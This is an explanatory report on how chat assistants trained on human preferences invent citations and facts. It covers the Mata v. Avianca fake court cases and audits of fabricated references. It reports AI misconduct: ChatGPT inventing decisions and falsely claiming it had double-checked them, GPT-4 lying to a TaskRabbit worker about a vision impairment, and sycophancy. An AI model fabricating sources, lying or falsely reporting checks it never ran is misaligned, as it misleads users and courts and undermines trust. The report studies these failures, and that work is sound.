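# Fabricated citations and facts in chat models trained on human preferences

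## How these assistants were trained and what counts as fabrication

Chat assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT (released in November 2022), Google's Bard and Meta's Llama 2 Chat run on large language models, programs that write by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. From the start, they had the well-known fault of inventing references. An assistant could return a believable author, a real journal and the title of an article that nobody had written. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) opens with references of this kind and mentions the lawyers whom a US court fined $5,000 in Mata v. Avianca for submitting invented cases.

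This fault is popularly called hallucination, which Merriam-Webster defines as a plausible but false or misleading response from an AI algorithm. That definition covers almost any believable mistake. Fabrication is a narrower term for presenting an invented source, quotation or specific fact as real, and it applies regardless of intent.

Developers tuned the assistants of 2022 to 2024 largely on people's judgments of which answers were better, before it became common to reward models for passing automatic checks. If these assistants already made things up confidently, rewarding models for passing such checks can't be the only cause.

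### The training stages

Developers first train a base model on a large body of text (two trillion tokens, or word-pieces, for *Llama 2* (2023)), adjusting it until it assigns high probability to the token that comes next. This objective doesn't distinguish true sentences from false ones or make the model answer questions. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) asked OpenAI's base model GPT-3, in French, for a short story about a frog who travels to ancient Greece. GPT-3 returned three more story assignments, which is a reasonable prediction of what follows an assignment on a web page.

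The next stage is imitation, which engineers call supervised fine-tuning. People write good answers to sample prompts, and the model learns to predict those answers token by token. Ouyang and colleagues built InstructGPT, the direct forerunner of ChatGPT, from GPT-3. About 40 contractors wrote and rated answers for it, and the imitation data covered about 13,000 prompts. According to OpenAI's launch announcement for ChatGPT (2022), trainers wrote whole conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, with help from model-written suggestions. Meta stopped at 27,540 written examples for Llama 2 Chat because its staff noticed that the tuned model's answers were often as good as the annotators' own, and decided that the annotators' time would be more useful for comparing answers.

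In the third stage, people compare answers. InstructGPT's contractors ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt. Meta's annotators chose the better of two answers and marked how much better it was. The developers then trained a second network, the reward model, to predict these choices. It takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number, which is higher for answers that raters would probably prefer.

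In the last stage, the reward model replaces the human raters. The assistant answers a prompt, the reward model scores the answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm called Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps the assistant from drifting too far from the imitation-stage model. InstructGPT was trained this way on 31,000 prompts without human labels. When an answer cites a journal article at this stage, no person reads the citation and no program looks it up, so its effect on the score depends on what the reward model learned from earlier comparisons.

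Preference training optimises a model towards the answers raters prefer, as judged by the raters themselves or predicted by a reward model. The methods varied. Meta combined PPO with rejection sampling, in which the model writes several answers and is trained further on the one the reward model scores highest. For the next generation, described in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta replaced PPO with Direct Preference Optimization, which trains directly on the preferred and rejected answers. Many of the answers used in the imitation stage came from models instead of people.

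All of this tuning takes little computation compared with the first stage. Ouyang and colleagues report that training GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days (one is a thousand trillion operations per second for a day). For the largest InstructGPT, the imitation stage took 4.9 and the reinforcement learning run took 60. Compute is a crude measure of influence, since those 65 petaflop/s-days changed the model's behaviour a great deal. But most of what the assistant could state about the world, and most of the gaps in its knowledge, must date from before any rater saw an answer.

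Outcome training rewards a model for passing an automatic check instead of relying on a rater's judgment. The clearest example is in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a report from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Its researchers took a base model, skipped the imitation stage, and rewarded the model (R1-Zero) for a correct final result and the right format. For mathematics, a rule compared the final answer with the known one. For programming, the code had to pass prepared test cases. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The researchers kept reward models out of the reasoning tasks because they had seen models learn to exploit them. R1, the version meant for the public, also learned from written examples, and the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in its second round of reinforcement learning included preference-based rewards. Comparing R1 with an older assistant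 therefore means comparing a model that had both outcome and preference training with one that had only preference training.

### "Trained only on human preferences"

Human preferences were only part of the older assistants' training, so the common description "trained on human preferences" is wrong if taken literally. Each assistant began as a base model and usually learned from written demonstrations before anyone ranked its answers. Some developers also based the reward on things other than human preferences.

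GPT-4 is the best-documented case. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes rule-based reward models, which are copies of GPT-4 that use a written rubric to classify an answer as, for example, a refusal in the desired style, an evasive refusal, or a safe reply. The classification fed into the reward. This automatic check tests whether the model refused properly, but not whether its statements are true.

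OpenAI also trained the reward model to penalise fabrication. Staff collected ChatGPT answers that users had flagged as untrue and gathered more labelled comparisons. For summaries and similar tasks, they had GPT-4 list the fabrications in its own answer, rewrite the answer without them, and check again, up to five times. They then added the original and corrected answers to the reward model's training data as a pair. Meta gave factual sources extra weight earlier, in the first stage of Llama 2's training, partly to "dampen hallucinations".

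In this report, a preference-tuned assistant is a chat model tuned by imitation and preference training, without outcome training, which means large-scale reinforcement learning on checkable answers. The published recipe for Llama 2 Chat supports this classification fairly directly. For GPT-4, the classification is partly an inference from the absence of any mention of outcome training, since OpenAI withheld most details of its training method. OpenAI did disclose that the first stage included part of the training set of GSM-8K, a collection of school mathematics problems, but that stage trained the model to predict the text of worked solutions and did not reward it for getting new problems right.

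### Fabrication, error, flattery and lies

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reports a clear case of fabrication. In May 2025, the researchers asked three popular assistants for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation. GPT-4o answered "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning", which is believable for a researcher in that field but wrong. The other two assistants gave different titles, also wrong.

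In an ordinary error, a model can choose the wrong real person without inventing anyone. One test question reported for GPT-4 asks for the surname of an American guitarist and rock singer, the son of an actor, whose first name is Elvis. GPT-4 missed the clue about the father and chose Presley, whose father was not an actor. The correct answer is Perkins.

An error is not always easy to tell from an invention, but asking the same question several times can help. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, three attempts gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January (the true date is in the autumn). A wrong answer that stays the same across attempts may be a mistake the model learned from somewhere, while one that changes each time probably isn't based on a learned fact. The prompt had also asked for a date only if the model knew it, so the model could have abstained. Abstention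 means saying that one does not know or declining to give the specific detail requested.

Sycophancy is telling users what they want to hear. If a user says they are sure that Sydney is the capital of Australia and the assistant agrees, the falsehood came from the user. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found sycophancy in all five assistants they tested, across four kinds of writing task.

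Lying requires more than fabrication. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) uses a standard philosophical definition, that to lie is to state what one believes to be false, intending the listener to accept it. The usual example comes from the safety tests of GPT-4. Testers had the model ask a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do small jobs, to solve a CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to keep out bots). The worker asked whether it was a robot. GPT-4, prompted to reason in writing, wrote that it should not reveal that it was a robot and should make up an excuse, and then told the worker that it had a vision impairment. This was a fabrication because the impairment was invented, and the case for also calling it a lie rests on the reasoning GPT-4 wrote beforehand.

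No such record exists for most fabrications. Ren and colleagues instead ask a model the same thing several times in neutral terms and treat a consistent answer as its belief. If the answers conflict, they record no belief and do not count a lie. By that procedure, the three birthdays would not be lies. Ouyang and colleagues thought they could not infer a model's beliefs, so they measured only whether its statements were true. The difficulty of establishing what a model believes is a good reason to keep intent out of the definition of fabrication.

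The categories can also appear together in one answer. Ouyang and colleagues asked GPT-3 and InstructGPT why it is important to eat socks after meditating. GPT-3 replied with some nonsense about tasting the essence of enlightenment. InstructGPT, the tuned model, replied that "some experts believe" that eating a sock helps the brain come out of its altered state, set out a few rival theories, and added that no hard scientific evidence supported any of them. It accepted the user's false premise and invented the experts, but unlike GPT-3's answer, its nonsense reads like a careful summary of a literature. The researchers picked this prompt to show a weakness, so the example can't be used to estimate how often such answers occur.

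### Two kinds of measurement

Published figures on hallucination often concern different tasks. OpenAI's GPT-4 report distinguishes two kinds of fabrication. In closed-domain fabrication, the model is given a text and adds information that the text does not contain, as when a summary includes something absent from the article. The added information counts as fabrication even if it is true. In open-domain fabrication, the model invents facts about the world from memory. Fake court cases and fake references are open-domain when the user has supplied no documents.

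Ouyang and colleagues reported that InstructGPT made up information 21% of the time, against 41% for GPT-3, on closed-domain tasks, such as summarising, extracting or answering questions from a supplied text. These tasks accounted for less than a tenth of the customer prompts in their comparison data, and the rates don't measure how often either model would invent a reference. Progress on closed-domain and open-domain fabrication can also differ. On OpenAI's internal tests, GPT-4 beat the preceding GPT-3.5 model by 29 percentage points at avoiding the closed-domain kind and by 19 at avoiding the open-domain kind.

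Kalai and colleagues use another division, between intrinsic hallucinations, which contradict the user's prompt (for instance, miscounting the Ds in DEEPSEEK), and extrinsic ones, which contradict the training data or the world. This division only partly matches the first, so comparing rates from different papers requires some care.

### What the older assistants can settle

Some people expect training on human approval to teach flattery and training on outcome checks to teach fabrication. There is some sense in this. Sharma and colleagues found that human raters were more likely to prefer an answer that matched a user's views, and that both raters and reward models sometimes favoured a well-written sycophantic answer over a correct one. An automatic check cannot be flattered, but it can reward a lucky guess. Suppose a correct answer scores one point and everything else, including "I don't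 know", scores zero. A guess with probability $p$ of being right then scores $p$ points on average, so guessing beats abstaining whenever $p$ is above zero. Kalai and colleagues make this argument about the tests developers use to compare models, and it applies to any reward with the same scoring.

If only models trained on checked outcomes fabricated, fabrication could be used to identify them. Preference-tuned assistants are the obvious place to test this. If these older assistants were already inventing references and court cases, that simple division between the two kinds of model fails. Outcome training might still make fabrication more frequent or change what models fabricate about, and evidence from the older assistants alone cannot rule that out.

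Fabrication in these assistants may not have started with preference training, which came after pretraining and training on human demonstrations. Kalai and colleagues argue that a base model will produce false statements even if every sentence in its training text is true. In 2022, OpenAI cited problems at more than one stage to explain why ChatGPT's plausible but wrong answers were hard to fix. Reinforcement learning had "no source of truth", and training the model to be more cautious made it decline questions it could answer correctly. Training on demonstrations also contributed, because the ideal answer depends on what the model knows, but demonstrators write answers based on what they know themselves. A contractor who correctly names an obscure book may teach the model to name books it has never learned about.

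Separating these causes requires measuring the same model before and after each training stage. The 21% and 41% figures compare GPT-3 with the finished InstructGPT, so even for closed-domain tasks they don't separate the effect of the imitation stage from that of preference training.

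## The invented court cases in Mata v. Avianca

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca because a metal serving cart had hit his knee on a flight from El Salvador to New York in August 2019. In January 2023, Avianca asked a federal court in Manhattan to dismiss the suit as too late, since the Montreal Convention, a treaty on international air travel, gives passengers two years to sue. But Avianca had filed for bankruptcy in May 2020, which automatically halts many claims against a debtor. If the filing also stopped the two-year clock (lawyers call this tolling), the suit might still be in time. Steven Schwartz, a New York lawyer on Mata's side with about 30 years' experience, mostly in state courts, used ChatGPT to look for decisions supporting this argument.

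What followed is unusually well documented because Schwartz later had to give the court his chat history. Judge P. Kevin Castel quoted the prompts in his sanctions opinion of 22 June 2023, *Mata v. Avianca, Inc.*, and compared the invented decisions with real court records.

### The prompts

Schwartz first tried Fastcase, his firm's legal research service, but couldn't search its federal database. He had never used ChatGPT for work and assumed it was "like a super search engine".

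His first prompt asked ChatGPT to "argue that the statute of limitations is tolled by bankruptcy of defendant" under the Montreal Convention. ChatGPT described the treaty, time limits and bankruptcy in general terms, wrote that the answer depended on the country where the suit was filed, and then stated that a bankruptcy filing does pause the time limit. That statement of law was already doubtful because courts, as Castel noted, have generally read the Convention as seeking a uniform time limit across countries. The answer cited no cases and contained no invented sources.

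Schwartz then asked ChatGPT to "provide case law in support" of the tolling argument. He followed with "show me specific holdings in federal cases" where an airline's bankruptcy had paused the limitations period, and then "show me more cases". Another prompt began "give me some cases". Castel wrote that the chatbot "complied by making them up."

Schwartz also asked to see the decisions. He recalled in a sworn declaration that ChatGPT each time gave him what it called a "brief excerpt", with a case caption, legal analysis and further citations. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawyer Explains How He Used ChatGPT to Produce Filing* reproduces the declaration at length. ChatGPT's tone was cheerful throughout. Weiser and Schweber (2023), in *The ChatGPT Lawyer Explains Himself*, found "sure" and "certainly!" in the printout, and one answer that ended with "I hope that helps!"

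The quoted research prompts were all worded as if such decisions existed. ChatGPT could still have replied that it knew of none.

### Inside the invented decisions

Schwartz wrote a brief from these answers. He could not appear in the federal court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca, who could, signed it without reading any of the cases. They filed it on 1 March 2023. Its main authority on tolling was Varghese v. China Southern Airlines, supposedly a 2019 decision of the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court. Techdirt's *Perhaps GPT Is Not Ready For The Supreme Court* quotes a passage from the brief in which the court answers "We agree" to the appellants' argument that bankruptcy had paused the time limit for suing.

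Two weeks later, Avianca's lawyers reported that they could not find most of the cited cases. In April, the judge ordered LoDuca to produce copies of nine decisions. Schwartz went back to ChatGPT for six of them and got partial texts. Willison (2023), in *Lawyer cites fake cases invented by ChatGPT, judge is not amused*, noticed that five of the exhibits were scanned screenshots with an arrow from the ChatGPT interface still visible. Two more were real decisions that Schwartz had obtained from Fastcase, though Avianca argued that neither was relevant to the point at issue. Schwartz couldn't find the ninth, Zicherman v. Korean Air Lines, because the brief had taken that citation from the invented Varghese opinion.

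Varghese looks like a judicial opinion at first. It names three real federal judges, Adalberto Jordan, Robin Rosenbaum and Patrick Higginbotham. Jordan and Rosenbaum sit on the Eleventh Circuit, but Higginbotham is a senior judge of the Fifth. The docket number and the citation, 925 F.3d 1339 (volume 925, page 1339 of the Federal Reporter, third series), are in the right format, but both belong to other cases. The Eleventh Circuit's clerk confirmed that no party named Varghese had appeared there since electronic filing began in 2010. Castel also traced the identifiers of two more of the six decisions to other cases.

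| Invented decision | Real case with that docket number | Real case at that citation |
|---|---|---|
| Varghese v. China Southern Airlines (Eleventh Circuit, 2019) | George Cornea v. U.S. Attorney General | J.D. v. Azar (D.C. Circuit, 2019) |
| Miller v. United Airlines (Second Circuit, 1999) | Vitale v. First Fidelity | Greenleaf v. Garlock (Third Circuit, 1999) |
| Petersen v. Iran Air (District of Columbia, 2012) | Cummins-Allison Corp. v. Kappos | United States v. ISS Marine Services (District of Columbia, 2012) |

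The years in the first and last columns agree in every row, so ChatGPT had paired each invented decision with a volume from the correct year. Some of the invented precedents cited in Varghese also lead to pages with decisions from the correct court. Varghese cites Holliday v. Atlantic Capital Corp. as a 1984 Eleventh Circuit decision. That case does not exist, but the cited page contains a real Eleventh Circuit decision from 1984, Gibbs v. Maxwell House. Three other citations in Varghese to non-existent Eleventh Circuit decisions also lead to pages with real Eleventh Circuit rulings.

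ChatGPT's invented citations mostly got the relation between volume, court and year right, but were wrong about which case begins on which page. The relation between volume, court and year is regular, so a model can learn it from many citations without remembering any one of them. The page on which a case begins is arbitrary and has to be learned case by case. Damien Charlotin, a French legal researcher, gives a similar explanation in The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026), saying that legal citations always follow the same format, which makes fake ones easy to generate.

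Some of the inventions seem to contain pieces of real citations. The real Zicherman v. Korean Air Lines is a 1996 Supreme Court case in volume 516 of the United States Reports. ChatGPT cited it as a 2008 Eleventh Circuit decision in volume 516 of the Federal Reporter. It did much the same with a real bankruptcy appeal, In re BDC 56 LLC, keeping the volume number (330) but changing the series. Two examples aren't many, but it seems unlikely that both volume numbers match by coincidence.

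Varghese also cites at least six real decisions, with correct names and citations, but misstates their contents. It attributes a quotation to El Al Israel Airlines v. Tseng, a Supreme Court case, that isn't in the judgment. It cites In re Rimstat as authority on bankruptcy stays, but that case is about punishing lawyers for misconduct under Rule 11, which the judge later applied to Schwartz and LoDuca. These errors are harder to catch than an invented case because anyone who looks up the citation will find a real decision.

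The Varghese opinion contradicts itself within a few pages. It opens with Susan Varghese suing over the death of George Scaria Varghese. The plaintiff then becomes Anish Varghese, whom an airline refused to board on an overbooked flight from Bangkok to New York. This plaintiff files for Chapter 7 bankruptcy (liquidation) as a tactical response to losing in the lower court, but the opinion later refers to a Chapter 13 bankruptcy (a repayment plan) without explaining the change. The text abruptly mentions arbitration, then breaks off without a conclusion. Castel called the legal analysis "gibberish".

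Miller and Petersen also contain errors. Miller applies the Warsaw Convention, a treaty on international flights, to the real 1991 crash of a domestic flight from Denver to Colorado Springs. It also lists a lawyer for the airline named Alberto R. Gonzales, which is the name of a former US Attorney General. Petersen confuses the District of Columbia with the state of Washington, and it cites itself, as Petersen v. Iran Air, as precedent for its main legal conclusion.

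The invented facts also fit the request. Schwartz had asked for cases about bankrupt airlines, and in Varghese the airline has filed for bankruptcy in China. In Miller, United Airlines files for bankruptcy in December 1992, about ten years before it really did. The episode resembles sycophancy in that ChatGPT supported a legal conclusion that came from the user, but it is fabrication because the judges, docket numbers and holdings came from ChatGPT.

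The realistic details also got past the little checking Schwartz did. According to Techdirt's *The Sanctions Hearing For ChatGPT Using Lawyers… Did Not Go Well*, he told the court that he couldn't find Varghese when he searched for it, but that the citation looked legitimate and he had "looked up the judge".

### ChatGPT's assurances

Schwartz's screenshots, quoted by The New Republic, show him asking ChatGPT "is Varghese a real case". ChatGPT replied that it was and gave the full citation. When he asked for its source, ChatGPT apologised for "the confusion earlier" and said that after "double-checking" it had found that the case "does indeed exist" and was on the research services Westlaw and LexisNexis. He also asked, "Are the other cases you provided fake". ChatGPT answered that they were real too and were in reputable legal databases.

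Willison objected that ChatGPT had no way to double-check anything. If he was right, the reply supported the old fabrication with a new one, a search that never took place. He guessed that ChatGPT gave this answer because people usually write "yes, I double-checked" when someone asks whether they are sure.

Unlike the earlier prompt "Provide case law", which presupposes that there is case law, the question "is Varghese a real case" leaves both answers open. The question about the other cases, if anything, encouraged ChatGPT to admit that they were fake, but it did not. The loaded wording of the research prompts therefore can't be the whole explanation. However, ChatGPT's earlier claims may still have been in the conversation when it answered, and the screenshots can't show how it would have answered the same questions in a new one.

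Schwartz gave the court two accounts of when he asked ChatGPT whether its cases were real. In an affidavit of 25 May, he swore that ChatGPT had "assured the reliability of its content", which Judge Castel took as a claim that it had misled him before he filed the brief or the copies. In his declaration of 6 June, he swore that he had asked only after the judge's order of 4 May, when he already suspected that Varghese was not real, and that the answer confirmed his suspicion. The screenshots are undated, so they don't show which account is correct. Castel counted the discrepancy as evidence of bad faith. It matters much less as evidence about ChatGPT, because the replies are the same in both accounts, but it leaves uncertain which version of the model gave them.

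### The sanctions

The judge held LoDuca, Schwartz and their firm jointly liable for a $5,000 penalty. He also ordered them to write to Mata and to each judge ChatGPT had named as the author of a fake opinion, enclosing that opinion. According to ABA Journal's *Lawyers who 'doubled down' and defended ChatGPT's fake cases must pay $5K*, he also dismissed Mata's suit because it was filed too late.

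Castel began his opinion by writing that there is "nothing inherently improper" about a lawyer using a reliable AI tool for assistance. Because he had raised the question of sanctions himself, he had to find that the lawyers acted in bad faith, and carelessness alone was not enough. He found bad faith mostly in what they did after Avianca challenged the cases. Schwartz knew that he couldn't find Varghese but didn't say so when he prepared the copies for the court. He also called ChatGPT a "supplement" to his research when it was the only source of his substantive arguments. LoDuca swore to an affidavit that he had no basis for believing, and got extra time by falsely telling the judge that he was on vacation. Castel also found that LoDuca had acted in bad faith by signing the original brief without making any inquiry. But he wrote that the record "now would look quite different" if the lawyers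 had admitted what happened soon after Avianca's reply in March or the orders in April.

The firm disagreed with the finding. In a statement quoted by ABA Journal, it said it had made a "good-faith mistake" in failing to believe that a piece of technology could make up cases "out of whole cloth".

### What kind of evidence this is

The fabrication in Mata is hard to dispute. The prompts are in a court file, opposing lawyers and a judge searched for the cases separately, and a court clerk confirmed that the most important one didn't exist. An ordinary user who wasn't trying to trick the model asked for help with his job. The preference-tuned assistant invented six decisions, produced text for them on request and, when he asked, said they were real. This is a clear counterexample to the claim that only outcome training makes a model fabricate.

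The court papers mention only "ChatGPT", without a model version. Weiser and Schweber put the release of GPT-4 in mid-March 2023, two weeks after the brief, so the original citations very probably came from an earlier model. The texts that Schwartz requested in April and the undated assurances could have come from either generation. OpenAI's published accounts describe both as tuned on human preferences, so the case still counts as one involving such a model, but nobody can repeat the test on the same model without knowing which one it was.

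On 27 May 2023, Willison gave ChatGPT 3.5 the fake citation for Varghese and asked for a complete summary. Sometimes it wrote a realistic one, and sometimes it apologised and said it couldn't find any information about the case. Earlier that day, he had found it surprisingly difficult to get a full description of the case, like the one in the lawyers' exhibits, without obvious warnings. He wondered whether the lawyers had submitted those texts deliberately to cover up an innocent first mistake, but he also pointed out that nobody could tell how the model had behaved before 1 March. The chat history, which became public in June, makes the cover-up theory less necessary, because it shows that a plain request for the Varghese opinion had been enough to get the text. Willison's test still suggests that the model could decline to invent a case, and that whether it did depended partly on chance.

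We can't tell from Mata v. Avianca how often ChatGPT invented cases. The case came to light because the citations were false, and nobody counted the lawyers whose ChatGPT citations were correct. Measuring the rate requires systematic tests with legal questions.

The transcript in Mata also does not show which training stage was responsible, though it gives some hints. The knowledge that volume 925 belongs to 2019 almost certainly came from pretraining, because the tuning data were far too small to teach the numbering of American law reports. The phrases "certainly!" and "I hope that helps!" seem to come from tuning, since a base model would not be especially likely to write like an obliging assistant. Neither clue explains why the model produced a case instead of replying that it knew of none. Pretraining, imitation and human ratings could each have encouraged that, and the transcript would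 look the same whichever was responsible.

### The count since Mata

Charlotin keeps a public database of such cases, *AI Hallucination Cases*. Its page gave a total of 1,455 in mid-May, and *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) put the total at 2,334 on 23 November 2026. The database covers decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI, with a few exceptions for unconfirmed AI use. Most involve fake citations, but some involve false quotations or misrepresented precedents. It excludes mere allegations and can't include fabrications that nobody noticed. Mata is the best-known entry but not the earliest. An Australian appeal court had already rejected fictitious authorities on 8 May 2023, in a case where it suspected a self-represented man of using a program such as ChatGPT.

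The numbers rose steeply through 2025 and have fallen during 2026. Robert gives 462 cases for the first quarter, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth up to late November. The last figure covers less than eight weeks, and recent totals may still rise as more decisions come to light. Charlotin attributes the decline largely to better models and tools, which is plausible because use of AI in legal work has been growing. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a survey in which 96% of summer associates (law students working at firms) said they used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. The database counts only detected cases and doesn't record how many filings involved AI, so it can't be used to calculate an error rate for any model.

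The count is even less useful for comparing training methods. Most of the people in these cases were representing themselves, and the court often had no way to know which program they had used. Social Science Space's *A status check on hallucinated case law incidents* (2026) found that most entries up to December 2025 did not identify a particular model, and that the rest included all the common ones. The Straits Times reports that people most often used mainstream chatbots, especially ChatGPT, and that specialised legal tools seem more reliable but also invent material. The count therefore mixes older preference-tuned assistants with later models also trained on checkable answers.

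One of the later cases closely resembles Mata. In May 2026, a federal judge in Louisiana fined a lawyer $1,000 over a brief written with Anthropic's Claude. Seven of the brief's quotations from earlier rulings either did not appear in those rulings or misrepresented them. A clerk had caught other fabricated quotations in the first draft. The lawyer asked Claude to correct the errors and filed the result without reading it.

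## How often these models invented references, cases and personal details

Researchers measure how often models invent references by asking a model for references on a set of topics and trying to find every work it names. For *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT* (2023), Walters and Wilder had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each write short literature reviews on 42 topics in the first week of April 2023. The topics were typical of first-year college writing courses, such as the original purpose of Stonehenge and the effects of Brexit on the British economy. The prompt told the model to act as an academic researcher and cite at least five scholarly works. The 84 reviews cited 636 works. Walters and Wilder looked for each one in search engines, library catalogues and publishers' websites. If they couldn't find an article, they browsed the journal issue that should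 have contained it.

GPT-3.5 invented 55% of its references and GPT-4 invented 18%. GPT-4 also cited almost twice as many works, so the number of invented references per paper fell less sharply, from about 2.9 to about 1.8.

The rates depended on the type of publication. GPT-3.5 invented 73% of the journal articles it cited but only 23% of the books. GPT-4 invented 18% of the articles and 8% of the books, but 70% of its 23 book chapters. Almost all of the invented articles named a real journal, much as the fake citations in Mata pointed to real volumes. A journal's name appears in training data far more often than the title of any one article in it.

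Among the references to real works, 43% of GPT-3.5's and 24% of GPT-4's contained a substantive error, most often in a date, volume or page number. In one of the 84 papers, GPT-3.5's output included a warning that its bibliography entries were samples, not actual sources.

Walters and Wilder collected six other early audits of ChatGPT, which found that between 17% and 94% of references were invented, although the highest rate came from just 18 references in geography. In *ChatGPT Hallucinates when Attributing Answers*, Zuccon, Koopman and Shaik (2023) asked ChatGPT for evidence to support its answers, and only 14% of the references it offered existed.

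Google's Bard invented references more often than ChatGPT in a medical comparison. Chelli, Descamps and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination Rates and Reference Accuracy of ChatGPT and Bard for Systematic Reviews*, started from 11 published reviews of randomised trials on rotator cuff (shoulder tendon) problems. In mid-2023, they gave each chatbot the criteria a review had used and asked for trials that met them. GPT-3.5 invented 55 of its 139 references, GPT-4 invented 34 of 119, and Bard invented 95 of 104. Bard's invented titles tended to resemble one another. In one answer, four of the five began with the same nine words about preventing bleeding in arthroscopic surgery. The chatbots often encouraged users to do their own research, but never suggested checking that the references were real.

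GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024, was probably one of the last major preference-tuned assistants, though OpenAI has not published enough about its training to be certain. In June 2025, for *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, Linardon, Jarman and colleagues (2025) had it write six reviews on mental disorders, asking for at least 20 references in each. It invented 35 of the 176 references (19.9%), and 64 of the 141 real ones (45.4%) contained errors. Together, 99 references (56%) were invented or contained errors. The paper's abstract gives this share as "nearly two-thirds", apparently because its discussion swaps the number of real references with errors (64) and the number without (77).

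Erdem, Hassett and Egriboyun (2024), in *Evaluating the Accuracy of Chatbots in Financial Literature*, found almost the same rate for GPT-4o when they asked for ten references on each of 15 finance topics. Gemini Advanced, a successor to Bard, invented all ten references on seven of those topics. The rate for o1-preview, an early OpenAI reasoning model, was 21.3%, statistically indistinguishable from GPT-4o's.

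| Audit | Model | References | Fabricated | Counted as fabricated if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walters and Wilder | GPT-3.5 | 222 | 55% | no work roughly matched both title and authors |
| | GPT-4 | 414 | 18% | |
| Chelli and colleagues | GPT-3.5 | 139 | 40% | two of title, first author and year were wrong |
| | GPT-4 | 119 | 29% | |
| | Bard | 104 | 91% | |
| Erdem and colleagues | GPT-4o | 150 | 20% | any of title, authors, journal and year was wrong |
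| | Gemini Advanced | 150 | 77% | |
| Linardon and colleagues | GPT-4o | 176 | 20% | no work closely matched both title and authors |

The definitions in the last column make a large difference to the rates. Erdem and colleagues' finance audit and Linardon and colleagues' study of mental health reviews both reported 20% for GPT-4o, but only the finance audit counted a real article with the wrong year as a hallucination. In the mental health reviews, 33 of the real references had the wrong year. Counting them would bring the total to at least 68 of 176 references, or 39%. The same adjustment would raise GPT-4's rate in Walters and Wilder's audit from 18% to at least 31%. Differences of ten or twenty points between audits may therefore reflect the definitions more than the models.

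### Questions about real court cases

In *Large Legal Fictions*, Dahl, Magesh and colleagues (2024) tested legal knowledge using 5,000 real cases from each level of the US federal courts (the Supreme Court, the courts of appeals and the district courts). They wrote 14 kinds of question about the cases and ran more than 800,000 queries on GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Llama 2 Chat and a text version of PaLM 2, the model family behind Bard. They could check the answers to nine kinds of question against existing legal databases. For these, they used each model's most probable answer, so the errors don't come from random sampling. They did not count abstentions as hallucinations.

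The best-known result is that the models hallucinated between 58% (GPT-4) and 88% (Llama 2) of the time. These rates pool all the checkable questions, so they don't measure how often the models invented cases. Some questions were about whether a court affirmed or reversed the decision below, where random guessing would be wrong half the time and the models did little better. Naming the wrong judge also counts as a hallucination, though that is often an ordinary error about a real person. These figures come from prompts with three worked examples before the question. Rates were lower without the examples, largely because the models abstained more often.

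The rates below are for cases from the courts of appeals, with no worked examples in the prompts. The questions about invented cases and false dissents each used a separate set of 1,000 test items.

| Question | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | PaLM 2 | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is this (real) case real? | 23.7% | 0.3% | 2.5% | 15.7% |
| Is this (invented) case real? | 3.4% | 79.9% | 67.4% | 0% |
| Which court decided it? | 49.0% | 64.5% | 70.3% | 70.0% |
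| What is its citation? | 72.7% | 75.4% | 100% | 99.9% |
| Who wrote the majority opinion? | 95.4% | 96.5% | 98.8% | 99.1% |
| Quote from the opinion | 0.1% | 0% | 99.9% | 99.3% |
| Name a case it cites | 93.4% | 97.8% | 99.7% | 99.9% |
| Describe a dissent that this judge did not write | 84.2% | 40.8% | 98.3% | 2.1% |

GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 almost never invented a quotation in this test because they almost always declined to give one. When the prompt included three examples of correct quotations, GPT-3.5 stopped declining and gave a false quotation every time, and GPT-4 gave a false one 64% of the time. Dahl and colleagues say the examples get around a "general reticence" that developers have tuned into commercial models. If that is right, developers had tuned these two models to decline, but adding the examples to the prompt was enough to undo it.

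The caution also varied by question. Without examples, GPT-4 declined to quote from 99.9% of the appeals decisions. When asked to name a case that a decision cites, it declined only 4% of the time, and 93% of its answers were wrong. A model that can't quote an opinion is unlikely to be able to name the precedents behind it, so the refusals to quote may have had more to do with reproducing text verbatim than with the limits of the model's knowledge.

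In Mata, ChatGPT assured a lawyer that the decisions it had invented were real. Dahl and colleagues tested whether models would confirm fake cases in this way. They made up cases such as SolarFlare Technologies v. Armstrong, gave them correctly formatted citations, and asked whether each case existed, yes or no. GPT-3.5 confirmed 80% of the fake appeals cases and GPT-4 only 3%. This is slight evidence that the assurances in Mata came from GPT-3.5, though the researchers tested later versions and asked their questions without a prior conversation full of the model's claims.

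They attribute GPT-4's good result to a tendency to deny that any case exists. That seems too harsh, since GPT-4 also confirmed 76% of the real appeals cases. Either it could partly tell real cases from fake ones, or names like SolarFlare Technologies were easy to spot as fake. Their explanation fits Llama 2 better, since it denied the existence of every real case when the prompt included worked examples.

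Two further tests used questions with false premises. One asked about a dissent by a judge who had not dissented. ChatGPT had already made this error in a well-known example, attributing a dissent to Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg in Obergefell v. Hodges, the same-sex marriage case in which she was in the majority. The other test asked for the year in which the Supreme Court overruled a decision that it has never overruled. GPT-4 supplied a year 53% of the time, GPT-3.5 82% and PaLM 2 every time. Dahl and colleagues classify this as a kind of sycophancy, but the invented years are also fabrications.

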